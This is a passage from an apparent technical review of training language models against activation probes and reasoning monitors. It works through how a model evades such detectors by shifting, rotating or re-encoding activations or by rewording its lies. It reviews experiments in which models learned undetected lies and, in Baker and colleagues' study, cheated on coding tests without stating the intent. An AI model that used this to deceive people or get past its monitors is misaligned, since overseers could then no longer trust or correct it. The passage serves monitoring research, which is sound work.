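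The measure of behaviour should not depend on the detector or on the source of its labels. Wehner and Fritz used one text classifier both to label the examples for their toxicity probes and to measure the model's toxicity after training. If that classifier misses sarcastic insults, the probes will probably miss them too, and a model that turns to sarcasm will seem less toxic on both measures. For the assistant, the developer can check each answer against the internal log, which doesn't depend on how the answer sounds, and then run the tests on the answers that conceal something.

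### A held-out detector

A held-out detector detects the same concept as A but is not used in training. The developer measures how well it separates lies from honest answers on the original assistant and on the trained one, using AUROC and the true positive rate at, say, a 1% false positive rate, with a new threshold set for each assistant. If the held-out detector does as well as before, A's score probably fell because the assistant exploited errors specific to A. If it does much worse, the assistant may have changed how it encodes lying, or the two detectors may share the error that the assistant exploited.

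A held-out detector is useful only if its errors are likely to differ from A's, and changing the random seed does little to ensure that. Wehner and Fritz's probes are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights. Such a probe has only one best set of weights for a given set of examples, so refitting it with another seed gives the same probe.

New examples from the same source help less than one might think. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes, each to a different 500 examples from one collection of toxic comments. The probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 75°, and Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that the probes are less likely to fail together. But a similarity of 0.25 is compatible with a serious shared error. Suppose each probe's weights are

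wᵢ = 0.4u + 0.3s + nᵢ

where u is the model's direction for the concept, s is an error that all ten probes learned from the common source, and nᵢ is noise peculiar to one probe. All of these are at right angles to one another, u and s have length 1, and the weights as a whole have length 1. Any two probes then have a similarity of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If bad cases sit at 2u, every probe gives them a total of 0.8. Moving them two units back along s lowers all ten totals to 0.2, and the model's encoding of the concept is still intact.

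The held-out detector should therefore use examples from another source, written and labelled by other people. It should also have a different design, because detectors can share errors that come from how they combine information. If two probes average over tokens, a long, harmless passage can dilute the signal in both, whatever data they used. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) tested how well probes work against models trained to evade them. Using 128 linear probes instead of 16, all fitted to the same examples, hardly increased the share of bad cases caught, but some probes that combined tokens differently kept working.

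Even a well-chosen held-out detector can mislead. It may keep working after a concept-level change if the original model encoded lying in two places and training altered only the one that detector A reads. It may also fail because the assistant now tells a kind of lie that the held-out detector never caught.

### Shifts and rotations

Some changes to the activations defeat every old detector but leave the concept exactly as readable as before. One example is the uniform shift that made the frozen harmfulness probe's threshold outdated. Adding the same vector c to every activation shifts all of a linear probe's scores by w·c, so a new threshold repairs the probe completely.

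A rotation does more damage. Suppose training turns every activation h into Rh, where R is a rotation, and adjusts the later layers to match. In the four-coordinate example, a quarter turn could carry lies from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 2). Detectors A, B and C give no weight to the fourth number, so they now score lies and honest answers alike, and no new threshold helps. Yet rotating a probe's weights along with the activations restores it exactly, because

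(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

A linear probe refit on the rotated activations can be as accurate as the best probe on the original activations, so the rotation counts as relocation.

Most rotations are smaller than 90°. If the direction rotates by an angle θ, a probe along the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes. At 30° it keeps 87%, and the loss may hardly show in the AUROC.

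### A refit detector

To refit a detector, the developer collects new answers from the trained assistant, labels them by checking the log, fits a new probe to the trained model's activations and tests it on held-out cases. A linear probe should succeed after an exploit, relocation or a change of wording, so its success doesn't rule out any of the three. For example, a refit probe would find lies at (0, 0, 0, 2) as easily as at (2, 0, 0, 0). If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, re-encoding is the most likely explanation.

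The result also depends on which examples the developer uses to refit the probe. Suppose the assistant encodes ordinary lies at (2, 0, 0, 0), as before, but enters a different state when the CFO asks about child safety and encodes its false denials at (0, 0, 0, 2). Honest answers stay at zero. A probe refit on ordinary lies and honest answers learns the weights (1, 0, 0, 0). It scores ordinary lies at 2 and the denials at 0, so it misses all the denials. If the developer adds labelled denials to the examples, the probe can learn (0.7, 0, 0, 0.7) and score both kinds of lie at 1.4.

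The first probe's failure shows only that the denials don't resemble ordinary lies in the direction the probe learned. They might still be readable from the model's activations. Gupta and Jenner observed both outcomes in models that behaved differently in certain situations. Probes refit on the models' ordinary activations still missed much of what happened in those situations, but replacing 5% of the examples with labelled cases from them improved detection.

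A developer who can label those cases already knows when the model enters the state. In practice, the second kind of refit is better for finding out what happened after someone has caught the assistant lying than for catching the lie. It can also succeed for the wrong reason. If all the labelled denials come from conversations with the CFO and all the honest answers come from elsewhere, the fourth number may encode only that the CFO is asking. The examples should also include honest answers to the CFO.

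A refit probe may also learn the assistant's new wording. If the assistant now phrases its denials in businesslike prose and its honest answers in a chatty tone, a probe can separate them without detecting anything about lying. One check is to give a simple classifier only the text and compare its performance with the probe's. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with probes for harmful requests. On prompts that used the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests ("kill a Python process", "kill a person"), the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On prompts from other benchmarks, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the weakest probe only 0.67, so most of that probe's performance there could be achieved from the text alone.

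Refit results also need a baseline from the original model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, linear probes refit on the honesty-trained models reached AUROCs of only 0.72 and 0.69 on MASK answers, but a probe on the original model reached just 0.73. The low refit scores therefore don't by themselves show that training hid dishonesty. The probes had learned from cases in which the model was told to lie, and they never transferred well to MASK.

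### The same text in both models

Wong and colleagues used the fixed-text comparison to separate changed wording from changed activations. It can't distinguish between an exploit, a shared artefact, relocation and re-encoding, because all four lower the old detector's score on the same text.

Scoring both the old and new answers is worthwhile. The earlier example gave three of the four scores below. Suppose the fourth, for the original denials in the trained model, is 0.75.

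| | Original model's activations | Trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original denials | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| New denials | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Of the total drop of 0.70, the new wording accounts for 0.30 when measured down the first column and 0.55 when measured down the second. Both figures are correct. They differ because the activations changed most on the kind of text the assistant now writes, so part of the drop depends on both changes together. A developer who reports a single percentage for wording should say which model they used to measure it.

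Running the held-out detector on the same texts shows whether it can recognise lies of this kind. If it scores the new denials high on the original model's activations but low on the trained model's, it can, so its failure comes from the changed activations.

One weakness of this comparison is that each model has to process some text it would be unlikely to write, which may make its activations unusual. The trained assistant might also represent someone else's lie differently from a lie it is telling. And a comparison that covers only the tokens of the text could miss the change, which may appear at later tokens. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave language models a text followed by a question about it and copied activations between versions of a model from different stages of training. From the middle layers onward, the activations that carried the effect of training were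 at the tokens after the text, such as those of the question.

### Intervening on the old direction

The first three tests show what detectors can read. To find out whether the model still uses its old encoding, the developer can alter the activations along u, the original concept direction, and compare the effect on the original and trained assistants. They should find u by intervening on the original model rather than taking it from A's weights, which include A's errors.

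Deleting the activation's component along u is more informative here than pushing along u. Suppose later layers add the first and fourth numbers to determine whether the assistant lies, and training has moved lies from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0, 1.5). Subtracting 2 from the first number lowers the sum from 2 to 0 in both the original and the trained assistant, so both become honest. The push works on the trained assistant because later layers still use the first number, even though most of the signal is now in the fourth. Deletion sets the first number to zero, which would stop the original assistant from lying but leaves the trained one with a sum of 1.5, so it will probably go on lying.

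After an exploit at (2, −2, 0, 0), deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, −2, 0, 0) and should reduce lying as much as it did in the original model. The same holds if the exploit relies on an artefact that several detectors share. Deletion may be the only one of these tests that distinguishes a shared-artefact exploit from relocation, because in both cases a held-out detector with the artefact fails and a refit detector succeeds.

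If deletion no longer has an effect, relocation may be the cause. The developer can check this by deleting the direction in which the refit probe's classes differ. If that reduces lying but did not in the original model, the assistant now depends on the new direction. With re-encoding, deleting any one linear direction may do little.

Another possible cause is that later layers have stopped using a direction that earlier layers still write. Laubrock's results make this plausible. In every model tested, linear probes could read almost perfectly whether a statement was true, even when it contained a negation, but several models' answers didn't reflect this until after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. In another experiment, adding 2,000 labelled judgments about whether a person or an AI had written a text changed the model's answers considerably but barely changed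 what probes could read from the text itself. If something similar happened to the assistant, the held-out detector would keep working while deletion along u did nothing. The detector would then be reading a by-product that further training could remove without affecting the lies.

Deletion is uninformative if it also had no effect on the original assistant, for instance because that assistant encoded lying twice. The developer should also delete random directions as a control, as in amnesic probing.

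### Detectors of related concepts

A change in how a model represents lying may affect related concepts, such as sabotage, flattery and concealment. Before training, the developer can build detectors for some of these and for a few unrelated properties, such as the language of a text. After training, they test each detector on examples of its own concept.

An exploit of A's errors should not affect these detectors unless they share the errors. A concept-level change should weaken them to the extent that they depend on how the model encodes lying. For example, if most saboteurs in the training examples also lied about what they did, the sabotage detector may have learned partly to detect lying, and would lose that part of its signal. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this pattern. It reports that when a model learned to suppress signs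 of a named concept, detectors for closely related concepts could weaken too, while those for unrelated concepts were largely unaffected.

The unrelated detectors help identify shifts and rotations of the whole activation space. If the language detector fails as badly as the lie detector, training has moved activations in general, and the developer has little reason to think the training targeted lying.

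This test is the least useful of the five for identifying the mechanism. One team usually builds all of these detectors from similar data, so detectors for different concepts can share an artefact. A change in where the model represents lying can also leave the sabotage detector unaffected. The test is more useful for finding which other safeguards need repair.

### What each mechanism predicts

The predictions below assume that the assistant still lies and that the developer has reset each detector's threshold. In the first four columns, training has changed the activations for a given text, while in the last column it has changed only what the assistant writes.

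| Test | Exploit | Shared artefact | Relocation | Re-encoding | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out detector | Works | Fails if it has the artefact | Fails | Fails | Works unless the new wording exploits an error it shares |
| Refit linear detector, with labelled examples of the lies | Works | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Refit nonlinear detector, same examples | Works | Works | Works | Works if flexible enough | Works |
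| Old detector on the same text | Lower score in the trained model | Lower score in the trained model | Lower score in the trained model | Lower score in the trained model | Same score in both models |
| Deleting the old direction | Reduces lying as before | Reduces lying as before | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces lying as before |
| Related-concept detectors | Work | Fail if they have the artefact | Weaken where encodings overlap | Weaken where encodings overlap | Mostly work |

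No single row separates all five columns. Real results will be less clear-cut than the table, because one training run can produce several of these changes at once. For instance, a partial relocation would weaken the held-out detector without making it useless, and deletion would reduce lying by less than before.

### The same training without the detector

All of these comparisons are between a model before and after training, and training changes activations even without a detector. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and ran them unchanged on later versions of the same models. Some of these were chat models, and others had been fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation). The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°. None of these models had been trained against a probe, so a 35° rotation in a model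 that had been would not by itself show that the probe caused it.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety about as much as the harmfulness direction. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How". The old probes still worked. Their AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set, and larger rotations did not come with larger losses. The angle between old and new directions is therefore a poor measure of whether a detector has failed.

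How much change to expect depends on the kind of training. In Tsatsos's comparison, the cosine similarity between a trained model's activations and the base model's was 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation, and at least 0.9998 in the available models trained only by reinforcement learning. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be unremarkable after distillation but surprising after similar reinforcement learning.

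The developer therefore needs a second model that gets the same data, rewards and number of training steps, but no detector score. Gupta and Jenner trained such a control, rewarding it for the behaviour but not for avoiding the probe. If a held-out detector's AUROC is 0.95 on the original assistant, 0.90 on the control and 0.70 on the assistant trained against detector A, then ordinary training accounts for 0.05 of the drop and detector pressure for up to 0.20.

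A developer who omits the control, a model trained without probe scores, can get even the direction of the effect wrong. When Wehner and Fritz trained a model with preference labels from their text classifier, refit probes reached an AUROC of 0.770. With labels from a single probe, they reached 0.926. Training without probe scores did more damage, but someone who saw only the 0.926 might blame training on probe scores. Each result comes from one run, and successful training leaves few toxic answers to test on. If only 11 of 100 answers are toxic, the AUROC depends heavily on those 11. A developer should run both versions several times and collect enough toxic answers from each.

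The control is unavoidably imperfect because the detector's score changes what the model is rewarded for. The two models may therefore end up behaving differently, which would account for some of the difference in their activations. Scoring the same texts on both models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Which results would settle the matter

Three results together would strongly support a **detector-specific exploit** in a given model: A scores the same text lower on the trained model than on the control, held-out detectors with different data and designs still work on that text, and deleting the old direction reduces lying as much as it did in the original model. If the held-out detectors failed but the deletion still worked, a **shared artefact** would be the better explanation. The developer could then look for a feature that the failed detectors all rely on and build a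 new detector from examples in which that feature doesn't predict lying.

For **relocation**, the held-out detectors should fail on text they could handle in the original model, and a linear probe refit on labelled examples should succeed. Deleting the old direction should have little effect, while deleting the new one should reduce lying. That reduction matters most, because it shows that the refit probe has found something the assistant uses. For **re-encoding**, linear probes should fail even when the developer refits them separately for each topic, while a nonlinear probe succeeds on new cases. The developer would also have to show that changing what the nonlinear probe reads changes the assistant's behaviour, which is harder than deleting a direction. **Changed wording** is the easiest to establish, because every detector would give the same text equal scores in both models.

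The control model should show none of these changes, or much smaller ones. If its changes are just as large, the detector didn't cause them, though the old detectors may still need replacing.

### Encodings that no detector covers

Failed probes can't prove that a concept was removed, because any finite set of detectors leaves some encoding untested, as Belrose and colleagues' worst case of an encrypted concept shows. A probe that works on new cases and passes the controls proves that the information is still readable. A developer can therefore establish more firmly that a concept was relocated than that it was removed.

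The objection is weaker against interventions that don't require knowing the encoding. Suppose the developer runs the trained assistant twice, once with a log of a child-safety incident, which it denies, and once with a log of a server outage, which it reports. The developer then copies the activations at certain tokens in one layer from the second run into the first. If the assistant stops denying that anything happened, the copied activations carried information that determines whether it denies or discloses, however that information is encoded. Laubrock applies the same principle when copying activations between versions of a model.

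Copying whole activations transfers a lot of information at once, including the fact that there was an outage. It can show where the assistant stores the information it acts on, but not that the assistant represents its denial as a lie. It also doesn't provide a detector. If a developer can switch the denials on and off this way but still can't build a probe that predicts them, that is good evidence that the model uses an encoding their detectors don't cover.

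## Experiments that used internal detectors to train language models

Several groups have trained language models using a detector that reads activations, then checked whether the behaviour improved and whether detectors still worked. Their evidence comes mostly from detector scores, and they seldom intervened on the old activation direction, so more than one mechanism could explain some of their results.

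### A lie detector that labels preference data

In Cundy and Gleave's setup, more expensive raters who can recognise lies label the answers that the lie detector flags, and the hurried raters label the rest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers in the dataset, DolusChat, including those for the smartphone assistant. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to build the detector, 90% to train the model and 5% for the final test.

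The detector is a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.993. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

The rewards (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a flagged lie) determine how often a label favours the lie:

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

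For an undetected lie this is the 73% given earlier. For a flagged lie it is 12%, although Cundy and Gleave report about 5%.

They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then continued with either DPO or reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave give detailed results for three trained models:

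| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all the runs, reinforcement learning produced mostly deceptive models when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the rate of lying increased gradually as the detector became less sensitive, but it stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

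When the detector catches 57% of lies, lying at random earns an average reward of 0.29, compared with 1 for honesty. The model lied 93% of the time anyway, so it must have learned to tell lies the detector tends to miss. Reinforcement learning makes this easier because the model writes several answers to each question and gets a score for each. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question, so the model has much less opportunity to learn which wordings evade the detector.

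The weight of the KL penalty, β, also affected the rate of lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a high β pushed the rate towards zero, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, every answer followed a template that began with a note about responding with caution and then cited "initial reports". β made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and no significant difference with DPO.

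### A reward model in place of the detector

During reinforcement learning, the rewards came from the reward model, which read only text, not from the detector. The language model could learn to evade the detector only if the reward model first learned which lies the detector missed, and a sensitive detector leaves few examples of those.

Cundy and Gleave examined this with a stronger reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences. This reward model recognised about 55% of the undetected lies when the detector had caught 70% of all lies, and about 35% when the detector had caught 88%. The language model's rate of lying was about 90% in the first setting and about 25% in the second. They doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone explains such a large change, but the stronger reward model generally led to more lying for a given detector.

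Some of the honesty achieved with sensitive detectors may therefore depend on the reward model not having learned the detectors' blind spots. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn these blind spots from fewer examples. But their lie detectors also improved slightly with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. Their training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

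False positives can also reveal what a detector responds to. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave penalised every flagged answer without sending it for review, so honest answers flagged by mistake also got −1. When the detector caught between 50% and 90% of lies, the results were similar to the earlier ones. Above 90%, where false positives were more common, lying increased again, possibly because the penalised honest answers taught the reward model which features trigger the detector.

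### How the undetected lies were worded

One DolusChat question concerns a virtual museum exhibit about the company PioneerTech. The assistant's instructions include a log showing that the company's environmental achievement is fabricated. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. In the dataset's deceptive answer, the assistant says that third-party auditors have verified them. This answer scores 0.99999 on the lie detector, while the truthful answer scores about 0.00000002.

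The detector's score stays above 0.999 when the same lie is written in casual English, in Russian or as a short poem. But Cundy and Gleave lowered it to 0.07 by writing a lie full of words common in the truthful answers, such as "unfortunately". The new answer is just as false, so the low score is an error in the detector.

They also sampled three answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. A direct lie scored 0.119. An evasive answer, which called the exhibit's goals part of a verified corporate strategy, scored 0.00064. The third answer, which admitted that no one had verified the company's efforts but still presented its fabricated goals as real, scored 0.000002. This last score may accurately reflect how little the original model represents the partly true answer as a lie. Changes in wording can therefore exploit a detector's errors, make the deception milder, or do both.

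The threshold had a large effect on which lies counted as detected. A threshold of 0.999 catches about 80% of lies, so the one used to train this model, which caught about 68%, must have been above 0.999. The direct lie that scored 0.119 would easily have gone undetected, even though its score was millions of times higher than the truthful answer's. In the run where the model lied 93% of the time, almost all its answers scored below the training threshold, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms.

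Cundy and Gleave computed the reported detector scores from the original model's activations, so all of this evasion came through wording. They also ran the old probe on the trained models' own activations for 100 questions. This check can show whether the probe scores the same text differently in the original and trained models, but without a refit probe or an intervention, it can't show whether the trained model encodes deception differently.

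### Toxicity probes before and after training

Wehner and Fritz did test old and new probes on the trained model's own activations. They used a version of Gemma 3 1B without alignment training because the chat version rarely wrote anything toxic. They asked the model to respond to toxic internet comments, and before training, 22% to 23% of its answers were toxic. The table gives their results for preference training (DPO) and for supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments. The last three columns are AUROCs.

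| Training | Toxic answers | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
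| Fine-tuning, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Surprisingly, DPO with labels from a text classifier lowered probe accuracy more than DPO with labels from probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that when probe scores determine which answer is better, the model can only tell good answers from bad ones if it keeps the features that the probes read, whereas a text classifier's labels give it no such incentive to keep them.

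A simpler explanation for why the training probes kept working is that DPO sends no gradient through them, so training didn't reward the model for changing its activations on a given text. This doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of label, however, because the same was true with the text classifier.

Chance may explain part of that difference. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rates, a standard approximation gives the 0.770 a standard error of about 0.09. Its gap from the single probe's 0.926 is about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference, and its gap from the ten probes' 0.992 is about 2.5, which is stronger evidence. But this calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs, and each condition had only one run.

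The refit probes also did worse than the held-out probes in all three DPO conditions. With enough data, a refit probe should do at least as well as an old one, since it could learn the old weights. The low refit AUROC of 0.770 may therefore partly reflect a shortage of toxic examples to learn from. Wehner and Fritz describe a low refit AUROC as a sign that the model has reorganised how it represents toxicity, but the old probes' 0.866 makes that reading doubtful here.

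Another problem is that the same text classifier supplied both the training preferences in the classifier condition and the labels used to measure probe accuracy. The model in that condition may have learned to write toxic answers that the classifier misses, and a probe that correctly flagged such an answer would be marked wrong.

Ordinary training can also make information harder to recover at the position where a model forms its answer. Laubrock fitted new probes to models before and after post-training that involved no detector. In four of six model families, the probes fitted after post-training recovered the information less well at that position on at least one set of texts. So even if the fall to 0.770 is real, it is not necessarily evidence of concealment.

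### Penalties from a frozen probe

In Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs, the probe's gradient reached the model. With the penalty, the toxicity rate fell from 38% to 35%, a difference of three answers in 100, well within chance. Compared with training without a penalty, AUROC was 0.032 lower for the training probe, 0.010 lower for the held-out probes, and 0.015 higher for the refit probes. A small detector-specific exploit would produce this pattern, but the largest AUROC difference is only about one standard error.

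The penalty in these runs was also mild, since it could never exceed 1 while the language-modelling loss was about 3.5. In separate runs, Wehner and Fritz increased the penalty's weight by up to a thousandfold. Toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty, and didn't fall steadily as the weight increased. Reducing the score on existing comments evidently did little to change what the model wrote.

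Every comment in the training data was toxic, so the model could have lowered the penalty by shifting all its activations in the same direction, and Wehner and Fritz think it did something like this.

The runs with frozen harmfulness probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* show the same problem under stronger pressure. There the model wrote its own answers, and the loss for each token was

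max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's total before any sigmoid and a positive z indicates harm. The loss is zero once z reaches −1, so training rewards any change that moves activations far enough across the boundary. Harmfulness stayed high whether the frozen detector was one linear probe or a set of 16 nonlinear ones. Making the detector more flexible was therefore not enough to prevent evasion while its weights stayed fixed.

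Updating the probe removes the benefit of a uniform shift, because the probe can cancel the shift by learning a new constant b. An improvement lasts only if training makes the activations for the model's own answers more like those for harmless examples.

One way to do that is to write harmless answers, and the models largely did. But the updates used a stored set of labelled answers, so a model could in principle keep representing the stored harmful answers in the old way while representing its own harmful answers differently. The drop in harmful behaviour is evidence that these models didn't do this. Fitting probes to newly labelled harmful answers from the trained model would test for it.

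### What changes without a detector

A shift across a fixed threshold can also happen when training involves no detector. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff, using problems whose answers are either derivable or not. It fitted probes for this difference on the original models and applied them unchanged to the trained ones, with a positive total meaning "derivable".

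In ten runs where the model's behaviour collapsed, the probe's average total was between +22 and +27 for derivable problems. It was between +2 and +13 for problems whose answers weren't derivable, so by the original cutoff of zero, the probe tended to classify these as derivable too. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. In six more runs on harder problems, where the original probe was less accurate, the AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.953. No detector was used in training, but a developer who had used this probe in training might have blamed detector pressure for the shift.

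*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides another baseline for the angle between old and new probes. It describes fine-tuning a model to play 30 personas and refitting a truth probe for each one. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, or an angle of about 14°. The rotations in the runs with updated harmfulness probes were much larger, at up to 90°.

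But the 14° figure comes from probes whose weights vary little between fits. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes differed from one another by an average of about 75° on the same unchanged model. Before interpreting a 90° rotation as relocation, a developer should refit the probe several times on the original model to see how much its weights vary.

### Rewards from a frozen copy of the model

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as medicine and law. One probe located factual claims in each answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When a claim looked false, the model decided in a separate conversation whether to keep, correct or retract it. Two more probes scored the corrections and retractions, and reinforcement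 learning rewarded those with high scores.

The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model gets no reward for an exploit or a concept-level change in its own activations. Its activations may still change as a side effect of training.

The trained model could still find wordings that the probes score too highly. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a battle, and the correction gives a different wrong year, a mistake the original model also tends to make. The frozen copy's activations may closely resemble those for a good correction. A probe can't reliably recognise errors that the original model doesn't represent as errors.

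Prasad and colleagues guarded against easier exploits. They used the original model as a judge to check that corrections were readable, specific and free of references to the grading. Because retractions are easier to write than corrections, they constrained the mix to about 60% corrections and 40% retractions. They also used a KL penalty to limit how far the trained model could move from a reference model, but partway through training they replaced the reference with the current version of the trained model, which allowed further movement. The judge and the reward probes both depend on the original model, so they may share its errors.

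As the most useful check, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the corrections separately using web search. The success rate under this grading improved during training, mostly in the first 300 of 360 steps. If the model had mainly been exploiting the probes, the probe scores would have risen without this improvement. Such gains can reverse with more optimisation, as they did with Gao and colleagues' reward models, but they hadn't by the end of these runs.

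Gemini was not fully independent, though, because it had also labelled the examples used to train the probes. A type of false claim that Gemini accepts could therefore earn high probe scores and also pass the final evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### How much of the fall came from training

The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but the trained model achieved this only with probes monitoring its answers and with the best of 32 proposed corrections inserted into the text. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

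| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less to begin with | 10 |
| Inserted corrections led to fewer hallucinations in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved hallucinations directly | 13 |

Only the 10 points are available without the probes at run time. They don't seem to come from the model making fewer claims, since it averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Most of the benefit depends on the monitoring system. The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.

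Prasad and colleagues checked both kinds of probe after training. They used the reward probes to choose among 32 corrections, first with the original model's activations and then with the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same, which suggests that the probes ranked corrections about equally well in both models, although the check used a single seed. The check couldn't detect a uniform shift in the scores, because that wouldn't change the ranking.

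The monitoring probes found 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when the model inserted corrections into its answers, and 85% of the claims they flagged were real hallucinations. Without inserted corrections, these figures were 61% and 88%. The probe that classifies claims had earlier reached an AUROC of 0.94, but Gemini had located the claims in that test. In the later test, another probe located them, so the results don't show whether training made the probes worse.

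There was also little reason to expect these monitoring probes to fail, because training rewarded the corrections, not the original answers, and the monitoring probes' scores never counted towards the reward. Their continued usefulness is encouraging for developers who use this method, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a model could get more reward by evading them.

### Models trained to evade detectors

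Other researchers have deliberately built evasive models to test what is possible. McGuinness and colleagues found that evasion carried over to concepts not used in training and to monitors fitted afterwards, although those monitors had not been fitted on evasive examples. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that evasion mostly failed against other monitor designs, which they attribute to their training objective. They also found that detection recovered when monitors were fitted on labelled examples of the evasion. Gupta and Jenner attributed about 70% of the fall in detection to changed text and the rest to changed activations. In a small 2026 project, a language model that answers questions about activations generally lost less accuracy than probes, but it lost more on the larger of the two models tested.

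These results show what models can learn when researchers train them to evade. They don't show how often evasion would arise in ordinary training.

### Which explanation fits each result

The table gives the explanation that best fits each result and the main question that remains.

| Result | Best explanation | What the evidence doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave, reinforcement learning | Changed wording | Whether the lies would also evade a separately built detector, and whether the model's encoding changed |
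| Wehner and Fritz, DPO with probe labels | Less toxicity, with no clear evasion | Whether probe labels really preserve accuracy better than classifier labels |
| Wehner and Fritz, probe penalty | At most a small exploit or uniform shift | Whether the differences are more than chance |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, frozen probe | Shared artefact (an outdated threshold) | How later layers adjusted to the shift |
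| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, updated probes | Better behaviour, with possible relocation | Whether the model uses the direction that the new probes read |
| Prasad and colleagues | Fewer hallucinations, with no clear evasion | Whether some wordings fool both the probes and Gemini |
| McGuinness and colleagues | Shared artefact or relocation | Whether the model still uses the old encoding |
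| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | An exploit of errors shared within one monitor design | Whether evasion that arose naturally would be as narrow |
| Gupta and Jenner | Mostly changed wording | Whether the changed activations were an exploit or relocation |

The question about the lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment would take fairly little work to answer. Because the trained model evades the detector through the text it writes, a developer could run its answers through the original model and score them with lie detectors built from other data. If those detectors also missed the lies, reading the answers and testing more examples of the same kind would help show whether the detectors share an error or the original model barely represents such answers as lies.

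Distinguishing a shared artefact from relocation in the models McGuinness and colleagues built would require deleting the old direction in the trained model.

The results without clear evasion are also hard to generalise. Neither Wehner and Fritz's DPO runs nor Prasad and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded the model for changing its activations or for unwanted behaviour that went undetected. Cundy and Gleave did reward undetected lies, but only through text. A model's encoding is most likely to change when training rewards the unwanted behaviour and the detector reads the model's own current activations. Wong and colleagues tested that combination on their coding task, but their results don't show whether the shift in activations was an exploit or a change in how the model represented cheating.

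## Training against detectors that read written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a detector can also read this text, often called a chain of thought. Before denying the incident to the CFO, the smartphone assistant might write that the log shows age-inappropriate recommendations and that admitting this would look bad. A language model that reads those sentences can flag the denial without access to the assistant's activations. If training penalises such sentences, the assistant may stop writing them but keep lying. It may still represent its denial as a lie, or training may have changed that representation too.

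### Penalising stated intent to cheat

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied an OpenAI reasoning model learning to write code. The model was rewarded for passing tests, and it found two general ways to pass without solving the task: ending the program before the tests ran, or having them skipped. It often wrote the plan in its reasoning first. A monitor built on GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it read both the reasoning and the actions, compared with 60% when it read only the actions.

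Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model became more capable and cheated less after a little of this training. After further training, it cheated at a significant rate without stating its intent, and the monitor did not detect the cheating.

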